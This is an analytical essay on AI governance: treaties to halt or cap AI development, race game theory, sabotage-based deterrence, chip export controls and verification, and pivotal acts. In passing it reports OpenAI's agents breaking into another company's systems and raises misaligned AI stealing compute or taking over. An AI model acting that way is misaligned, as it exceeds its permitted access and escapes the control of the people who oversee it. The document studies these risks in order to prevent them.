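In November, Kapoor and Narayanan launched a nonprofit with Rishi Bommasani, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Its founding statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), still holds that human and organisational change will set the pace. One of the lab's projects is to measure progress towards self-improving AI, to give early warning of it.

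Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can gain time, but STABL does not aim to keep adoption slow. They object to protecting existing institutions for their own sake, and want to know, for example, whether drug trials could be faster. For safety, they favour a wide range of defences, of which they consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them, the most neglected. Their case against expecting catastrophic misuse and misalignment relies heavily on such defences, so it depends on governments and firms doing work that, by the founders' own account, they have neglected.

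## International agreement to stop or limit AI development

A technical plateau or slow adoption would protect people without anyone choosing it, but governments could also decide to stop AI development. Cappelen and colleagues call this a cultural plateau. Its advantage over their other survival stories is that it does not require powerful AI to be impossible to build or easy to control. It does require rival governments to agree to stop, and then to refrain from building something they know they could build.

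### Three forms of agreement

A ban on more capable systems would let people keep using existing AI but forbid anyone from building anything stronger. Cappelen and colleagues worry that the line between the two would be unclear. A company might gradually improve an existing model, or connect it to better tools, and insist that it was still the same model.

A cap with licensing limits something that inspectors can count, usually the compute used in training. Developers may not train anything above the limit, and they need permission for runs somewhat below it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of this kind, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. However, compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve.

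Red lines forbid particular uses or abilities without restricting the rest of AI development. In 2024, for example, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments could likewise agree to ban the release of models that can design new pathogens.

A ban or strict cap that everyone obeyed would have much the same effect as a plateau at the same level. It would mostly close the routes through misalignment and gradual disempowerment, but much of the danger of war and some of the danger of misuse would remain because existing systems would stay in use. An agreement also leaves a motive for war that a plateau everyone recognised would remove, since a government that suspects its rival of cheating may want to strike before the secret project succeeds. But governments could also agree to withdraw dangerous systems already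 in use, which would set a lower ceiling than any plateau now can.

Red lines block much less than a halt to development would. The red line on nuclear weapons reduces the risk of catastrophe through conflict, and one on pathogens would reduce the risk from misuse, but a company could respect both and still build a superintelligence that nobody could control. Gradual disempowerment crosses no obvious line, because each step is only a firm or a ministry buying a useful product.

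### Why a ban is hard, and what might bring one about

Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles. First, people do not agree that AI threatens humanity. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, who said in 2024 that there was no emergency yet, just "a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". Second, powerful AI is tempting because it is profitable, engineers enjoy building it, and it becomes harder to give up as people work it more deeply into their lives and businesses. Third, developers are racing each other. A developer that succeeds keeps most of the reward but shares the risk with everyone else, and if it stops, its rivals still create the same danger.

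They also describe ways past these obstacles. People might think it through and conclude that building such systems would be wrong, as they eventually did with slavery. Or rulers might ban AI because it threatened their own position.

AI systems might also argue for a ban themselves. One possible reason is that they would not want to improve themselves, an idea Cappelen and colleagues take from the legal scholar Peter Salib. This is hard to rely on, because by the time AI could persuade the world's governments to give up something so valuable, it would already have a dangerous amount of influence, and people would be depending on its good intentions.

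Accidents look like the most plausible route to an international agreement to stop or limit AI development. A disaster might convince people that the danger is real, and it would give governments something obvious to ban. Cappelen and colleagues point out that small accidents are likely but rarely change policy, while accidents big enough to force a ban are much less likely. People would also have to see that AI was to blame and that no small adjustment would have prevented the accident. The Hindenburg fire ended the airship industry, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents was a weak trigger by these standards. AI was plainly responsible, but nobody died, and people could blame the way a single company ran its tests.

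Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest a different kind of shock in *Automation and its Discontents*, a commentary that Cappelen and colleagues quote and answer. If AI put many people out of work quickly, the unrest might shift politics in favour of a ban on further capability research. They conclude that people worried about AI safety should be ready to use that unrest, and that fast automation might be safer than slow because it would provoke more unrest.

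In reply, Cappelen and colleagues say they know of no good example of unrest over jobs that permanently ended automation in a whole field. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed. A small exception is New Jersey, where an old law partly inspired by fears for pump attendants' jobs still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol. Angry American workers also have little influence on Chinese policy, and if Europe alone banned AI development, the countries that carried on would grow faster and have even less reason to join. Finally, rapid automation would make economies dependent on AI sooner, which would make a ban harder. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure how to weigh this against the extra public support for a ban.

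The proposal also has a timing problem. Most executives surveyed in early 2026 said AI had not affected employment at their firms. If adoption stays slow, AI may become dangerous before the unrest begins.

### The race as a game

A simple game shows why each side might race even though both would prefer that neither did. Two governments, A and B, each choose whether to stop or race. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for A and then for B.

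| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two governments, A and B, are each deciding whether to race to develop AI or stop. If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by stopping. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by stopping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to stop does not help, because each government would still gain by breaking its promise.

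Now suppose both governments believe that winning is itself dangerous, since the winner might lose control of what it has built. Racing alone is then worth only 2. If B stops, A now does better by stopping too, so once both have stopped neither has a reason to start again. But if B races, A still does better by racing, and the two could get stuck there instead. A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will stop with probability p, stopping is worth 3p on average and racing is worth

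2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p.

Stopping is better for a government only if the probability that the other will keep its word is more than one half. So an agreement needs both governments to believe in the danger and each to think the other will probably keep its word.

Inspections could partly make up for a lack of belief that AI is dangerous. In the original game, racing alone is worth 4. If B intends to stop but has a probability q of catching A early enough to join the race, cheating is worth 4(1 − q) + q, or 4 − 3q, to A. That is less than the 3 A gets if both stop whenever q is above one third, so A would stop even without fearing AI. Inspections would have to be more reliable if racing alone were worth more. If it were worth 10, B would have to catch A in time more than about 78% of the time.

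### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, has published a detailed plan for a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty of fifteen articles. The treaty would last until superintelligence could be built safely, possibly for decades. They want it to cover the whole world because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and no others did, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

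The proposal defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the proposal limits training compute instead. Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. Runs above 10²⁴ operations are forbidden, as is adding more than 10²³ operations of training to an existing model.

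This limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, which took about four times the maximum compute. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. They compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

The treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues regret but consider unavoidable. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years of that, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take

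10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²¹,

which is low enough to need no permission at all. The treaty would therefore forbid or monitor work on more efficient training and on better AI chips, while allowing research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

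The United States and China would run the treaty through a council in which each has a veto. Their inspectors would check how owners use large groups of AI chips, and other members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers. If sanctions and other pressure failed to stop a forbidden project, a member could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb them, even in a country that had never signed. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but only after handing over or disabling its large AI computers.

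The United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites, because inspectors can visit a suspicious site only if the council agrees unanimously. Scher and colleagues rely instead on spies and whistleblowers to expose cheating by either country. They think these sources would probably notice a big secret project but might miss a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

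Scher and colleagues also warned that AI progress could weaken their plan, which they thought would have been enough if governments had adopted it in late 2025. The plan limits how people train AI but not how they use it, because it was meant to stop development before AI could do much of the work of AI research. AI has since begun to speed up that research considerably, so a government that adopted the treaty now might also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would take more intrusive measures.

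### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking. It also argues that a treaty without inspections would be "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and that some states would break a treaty not backed by the threat of force. The draft treaty includes both inspections and force, so the objections about inspections and force are better arguments against a weaker agreement, but the objection about armed forces applies to either.

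Hendrycks and colleagues propose an alternative that relies on what rivals would do anyway. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If China learned that an American project was close to superintelligence, it would have a reason to disable the project first, because it would be in danger whether the Americans kept control of the system or lost it. The United States would have the same reason to disable a Chinese project. If both governments know this, neither gains much by trying to build superintelligence.

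They describe a ladder of steps that a state could take against a rival's project:

1. Spy on it, for instance by breaking into its developers' phones and messages.
2. Damage it secretly, by tampering with training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Attack its data centres or their power supply openly with computer viruses and other cyberattacks.
4. Bomb the data centres.
5. Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

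Training runs go wrong for many innocent reasons, which would help to disguise sabotage. Data centres are also difficult to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, at a total cost of several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

Suppose that successful sabotage would leave a lone racer with nothing in the original race game. A one-in-four chance of success would then lower the expected payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, which equals the payoff of stopping, and any higher chance would make stopping the better choice. Each government must believe that the other can and will carry out the threat, but neither has to fear AI or trust the other.

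Hendrycks and colleagues think governments would have to work to maintain this balance. They want governments to make the escalation ladder clear to each other so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, to build data centres far from cities, and to agree not to fortify them. Inspections would let governments distinguish a dangerous project from a computer that only runs chatbots. They also mention joint off-switches. With these measures, deterrence would look much like the draft treaty, which also relies on sabotage and bombing if everything else fails.

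Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but warn that sabotage could lead to a wider military conflict. They also warn that if better surveillance and computer security made secret sabotage and cyberattacks impossible, missile strikes would be the only option left, and every crisis over AI would involve deciding whether to bomb another great power. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that a stable balance requires each side to be able to see and disrupt what the other is doing. Their historical examples include attacks on the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. North Korea got the bomb anyway, and none of these cases involved two equally strong powers threatening each other.

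It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. AI improves in small steps, so there may be no single event to respond to, as there is with a missile launch, and the computers that run a company's ordinary services can also do AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default situation, yet in 2026 American and Chinese companies kept releasing stronger models, with no publicly known sabotage by the other side's government and no sign that fear of it had slowed anyone down. Perhaps neither government thinks its rival is close enough to be worth attacking, or perhaps the sabotage is still secret.

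Deterrence targets big national projects, so it mainly reduces the danger from misaligned superintelligence and from a state that wants to dominate the world. It would not stop a small group from misusing an existing model. To prevent such misuse, Hendrycks and colleagues propose separate controls on chips and model weights. Deterrence would do nothing about gradual disempowerment. As for conflict, it replaces the danger of an unexpected preventive war with a permanent threat of attack.

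### Diplomacy in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check their work. And AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

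None of these is a ban or a cap. The guardrail on human control could become one if taken literally, though Burnham has not proposed going that far. Britain's AI Security Institute says there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If developers had to show that people can control a system before building it, they could not, for now, build much more powerful ones.

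Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But Britain does not lead AI development, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that it needs the United States and China to take part.

The United States and China have at least begun to talk. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). These agreements could help prevent a war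 that starts from a misunderstanding, but they do not limit AI development. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as short on breakthroughs and notes that Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control. At least one of the two governments therefore does not seem to think that winning the game would be dangerous.

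Scher and colleagues outline six stages by which the world might reach their treaty and eventually build superintelligence safely. The first stage includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. The second includes secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on important AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. Governments would negotiate limits in the third stage and put them into force in the fourth. The United States and China have completed part of the second stage and little of the first.

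The companies cannot easily agree on a slowdown by themselves. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could hold safety talks. Whatever the courts decide, the threat of such lawsuits gives companies a reason to wait for governments to act.

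Diplomacy on autonomous weapons has been slow. After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for them. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts now have two years to draft a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding.

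An agreement that limits AI capabilities therefore looks unlikely within the next two or three years, though a shock could change this quickly. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but they kept building nuclear weapons for decades.

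### Chemical weapons, cloning and the bomb

Cappelen and colleagues suggest the agreements against chemical weapons and the taboo on human cloning as models for a ban on AI research. Nearly every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining. The convention also lets members demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but none did so in its first 25 years. The draft AI treaty copies this provision.

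Governments would give up far more by stopping or limiting AI development than they did by banning human cloning or chemical weapons, because AI is valuable to almost every army and business. Many countries forbid human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person, although the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. Disgust probably helped, and so did a lack of demand, because cloning people would not make any country stronger and would enrich very few people. Chemical weapons were easier to give up because modern armies had more useful weapons.

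Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, since governments badly want them and fear them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea left the treaty and built them too. Four new nuclear states in more than half a century is a good record for such a treaty. But Scher and colleagues think that even one country building superintelligence would be about as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed four times.

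## Control of advanced chips

A treaty that limits AI development needs a way to detect cheating, and the draft by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on counting chips. Training or running a leading AI system at scale takes thousands of specialised chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why these chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. A large cluster uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. A seller can withhold a chip, whereas anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a finished model. Inspectors can measure how much computing a set of chips can do, and only a few companies can make them.

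### From the lithography machine to the data centre

| Stage | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers plan the circuits | Nvidia designs most AI chips. AMD, Google, Amazon and China's Huawei design others |
| Lithography | Machines print the finest patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of these machines |
| Fabrication | Factories turn the silicon into chips | TSMC in Taiwan makes the great majority of the most advanced chips |
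| Memory | Stacks of very fast memory feed data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it |
| Data centres | Operators connect thousands of chips | Many companies and governments, in dozens of countries |

Control is easiest in the middle of the chip supply chain and hardest at the end. A government that can stop ASML from selling machines to a country can hold back that country's chip industry for years. But this doesn't affect chips already in use. Once chips leave the factory, they pass to resellers, cloud companies and their customers, any of whom might move them or rent them out.

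### What chip control could do on each route

Whoever controlled the chips could affect all four routes. They could prevent anyone from training a system too capable to control, which would help against misalignment and would keep small groups from building a dangerous model. Rival governments could check that each was keeping a promise to stop, so each would have less reason to attack first. A limit on the total number of chips would also limit how many AI workers firms could run and how fast those workers could replace people, a problem few other policies address.

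However, chip control can only enforce a decision to limit AI, which somebody still has to make. A government can also use the same powers to try to win an AI race. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, says in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) that it wants to secure the benefits of "U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". If the United States kept the best chips for itself and used them to build superintelligence as fast as possible, its export controls might work perfectly and still leave every route to catastrophe open.

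### Export licences and reporting thresholds

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but the rules have changed repeatedly. In January 2026 the Bureau loosened them by considering licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The seller has to show, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, that the buyer screens its remote users, and that total shipments of the chip to China will be no more than half of what American customers have received. This last condition protects an American lead but sets no fixed limit on China's supply. If American customers received four million of a chip instead of two million, the maximum for China would rise from one million to two million.

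In November the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting access abroad to chips they could not buy. Under the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses advanced American chips to supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. Sellers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of smuggling, unless the buyer is American.

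Other laws use compute to decide which developers must report to the government. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must notify regulators. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Neither law forbids training above its threshold, but a government that wanted a cap could start from these thresholds.

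### Checking where chips are and what they compute

To find out whether a chip went where its export licence specified, a regulator needs a registry of chips and some way to check it. In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen recommend that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even as it changes hands. They think the best way to check is for trusted servers to send each chip a signal and time its reply, and for inspectors to visit wherever the result looks suspicious.

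The timing works because nothing travels faster than light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler could make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it look closer without extracting the secret key that identifies it. Feldgoise and colleagues expect such a system to produce useful leads at a bearable cost, but warn that it has serious shortcomings that policymakers have largely overlooked. One limit is that a chip in Malaysia will pass the test even if everyone using it is in China.

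Congress may soon require something of this kind. A version of the Chip Security Act put forward in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in June would give the Commerce Department a year to require exporters to fit chips with a mechanism that reveals whether someone has diverted them. The industry's trade association called the idea "potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a congressman says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it. By December, Nvidia had announced that certain foreign cloud providers would have to use its software to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). At that point, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the act in the annual defence bill.

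The bill would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead of signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random, because a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits.

A treaty would also need to check what people use chips for, and here the main proposal is older. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a system with three parts:

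1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, detailed enough to prove to an inspector how it produced the weights in a snapshot.
3. Governments monitor the supply chain so that nobody can build up a large stock of chips that inspectors don't know about.

An inspector would then examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for what was on them. Suppose that a secret training run uses 1% of all registered chips, and that each of those chips holds an incriminating snapshot. If the inspector examines 300 chips, the chance of finding at least one from the secret run is

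1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This is true whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million, so inspections could be fairly cheap. But if the secret run uses only unregistered chips, the chance of detecting it is zero, so the third part matters a great deal. The second part is the hardest technically, because an inspector has to be able to verify the record without learning the developer's secrets or repeating the whole training run. The Chip Security Act's main requirement concerns where chips are, so it would not provide this kind of check.

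### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Many chips have already escaped American controls. Feldgoise and colleagues call the diversion of chips to China "indisputable", though they say nobody knows the exact volume. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that China has obtained restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That would be about a million chips if each needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling.

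Some of the evidence for chip smuggling comes from public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is mainly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. The gap is suspicious because the servers that came through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. These prices don't show how many chips were illegal, but they are hard to explain without a large trade in AI hardware.

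The November rule seems to have had some effect within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia, and that data centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Other gaps remain. For example, Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

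China can also make its own chips. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls have given Huawei and its rival Cambricon a market without Nvidia, which subsidies could not do. This is a real drawback of the policy, although customers alone will not get Huawei the lithography machines and fast memory it needs to make chips as good as Nvidia's in large numbers. The MATCH Act, another of the bills that lawmakers hoped to attach to the defence bill, is meant to keep chip-making equipment from China, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

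### How far behind Chinese models are

Export controls have not kept Chinese developers from building advanced AI, since Chinese models are not far behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag of open-weight models at four months from January to May 2026.

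These figures may make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

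A short lag does not prove that the controls failed. Without them, Chinese companies might be ahead, or might run their models for many more customers. They can also save compute by training on the answers of American models, a practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to restrict, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026). But controls that leave a rival a few months behind would do little to enforce a halt. On Raschka's figures, a Chinese company might now catch up with a paused United States in three months, rather than the six that Scher and colleagues estimated.

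### Models that need less and less compute

The main objection to chip control is that a given level of AI ability takes less compute to reach every year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single scale of ability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. They then estimated how much of the improvement came from using more compute and how much from better methods. Epoch AI's summary of the work says that reaching the same ability takes about six times less training compute each year. A result that needs 10²⁶ operations today would in three years need

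10²⁶ ÷ 6³ ≈ 5 × 10²³.

An earlier study covering 2012 to 2023 found a factor of three per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a factor of 16 to 60 per year for 2023 to 2025, by comparing the models that had reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. A commenter on LessWrong replied that most of this result came from a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for poor methods.

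| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in three years for what takes 10²⁶ now | Time for the requirement to fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 5 × 10²³ | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 2 × 10²² | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years |

The last column matters for the draft treaty, which forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and does not restrict those below 10²². If the computation needed to train a given model fell sixfold each year, a model just above the upper limit today could be trained without permission in less than three years, unless the treaty's restrictions on research slowed that decline.

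The November export rule has a similar problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies once a data centre supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 H200s. An H200 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A training run that achieved 40% of that rate on 760 H200s would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold looks strict today, but the same run would reach 5 × 10²³ operations in under three weeks.

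Existing compute thresholds may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable in the world at release. He said better algorithms had driven recent progress more than extra compute had. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss many of the models that regulators most want to know about.

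Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both statements can be true, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. They try many ideas and have to test the promising ones on fairly large models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a forecasting model in which a slowdown in compute also slows the improvement of algorithms. If they are right, the sixfold yearly gain depends partly on today's huge spending on chips, and a strict limit on chips would reduce it. Their model excludes by assumption the case that would most weaken chip control, in which AI quickly improves its own algorithms without needing more compute.

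Efficiency gains may also help a small secret project less than a large one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the designs it replaced grows with the amount of compute. Efficiency gains measured on the biggest models could therefore overstate what a cheat could do with a few hundred chips.

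A cheat with more chips might spread them across many sites and use distributed training, in which each site trains a copy of the same model and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. If 10,000 chips were split evenly among a hundred sites, no site would use enough electricity to look like a major AI project. Training this way is slower and more awkward, since the sites have to exchange a lot of data. The November rule counts linked data centres as one to prevent this, but that works only if somebody knows they are linked. A complete registry would help more, because it would show who owned the chips however widely they were spread.

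### The chips needed to run AI at scale

Even if training became very cheap, running AI on a large scale would still take many chips. Suppose, for illustration, that one chip can run ten agents at a useful speed. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem would then need 1,000 chips, but the 50 million in Amodei's "country of geniuses" would need five million, too many for anyone to hide from inspectors. A limit on the total number of chips would therefore work best against dangers that depend on huge numbers of AI systems, such as a takeover by millions of human-level systems. The clearest case is gradual disempowerment, because firms cannot replace most workers without enough chips to run the AI that would do their work.

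Better methods would weaken this limit too. If the computing needed to run an agent also fell sixfold every year, about 23,000 chips could do the work of the five million after three years. But firms might respond by running more agents or giving them harder problems, so a limit on chips could still hold them back. A misaligned system might also steal computing power. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's systems, and a registry of chip owners would not reveal who was secretly using the chips. Checks like those Shavit proposes might reveal the intruder if inspectors looked soon enough.

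Chip control helps least against misuse by small groups, because a capable model can run on a single powerful server or a few rented chips. Chinese open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, so most of the protection would have to come from stopping every developer, including Chinese companies, from training a dangerous model. Chip control also does little about war, because existing military uses of AI need only a modest number of chips.

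## A well-meaning leader that secures the world early

Chip control can enforce limits on AI, but somebody has to choose the limits, and rival governments may never agree on them. Whoever first builds AI that gives them a decisive advantage might not need that agreement. If that company, government or coalition meant well, it could use its lead to stop anyone from causing a catastrophe. This approach appeals to people who expect no treaty in time, but it would give one actor more power than anybody has ever had.

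### Singletons, pivotal acts and a vulnerable world

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A world government could be a singleton, whether democratic or not, and so could a superintelligent machine. A singleton could leave most of life alone, and a machine might enforce a few background rules while people hardly noticed it. But any singleton could solve coordination problems, such as an arms race that every side would rather avoid. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form.

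One way to form a singleton is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. The forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether a technology provides such a lead depends on what everyone else has, so one that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough now.

Readers of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* debated how large the lead would have to be in the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first few atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still produce only a modest share of the world's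 output. He also thought governments would be more likely to seize such a firm's assets than to let it take over. A decisive advantage would therefore probably require a rapid jump that the rest of the world did not expect.

AI companies have since grown much larger. Anthropic's revenue is running at about $81 billion a year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. A project with that budget would need to become only about 120 times as productive to match Christiano's example.

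Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that while only a few developers have AGI, one of them must carry out a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His reason is that he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. His example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on. He uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and doesn't advocate it. He also argues that no AI weak enough to be obviously harmless could carry out such an act. A weak AI might improve public debate, for example, but a careless competitor could still destroy the world six months later.

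Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a more general reason to want a stabilizer. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, where one ball might destroy the civilisation that draws it. An example of such a ball would be a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and some of the many people and governments always have destructive motives.

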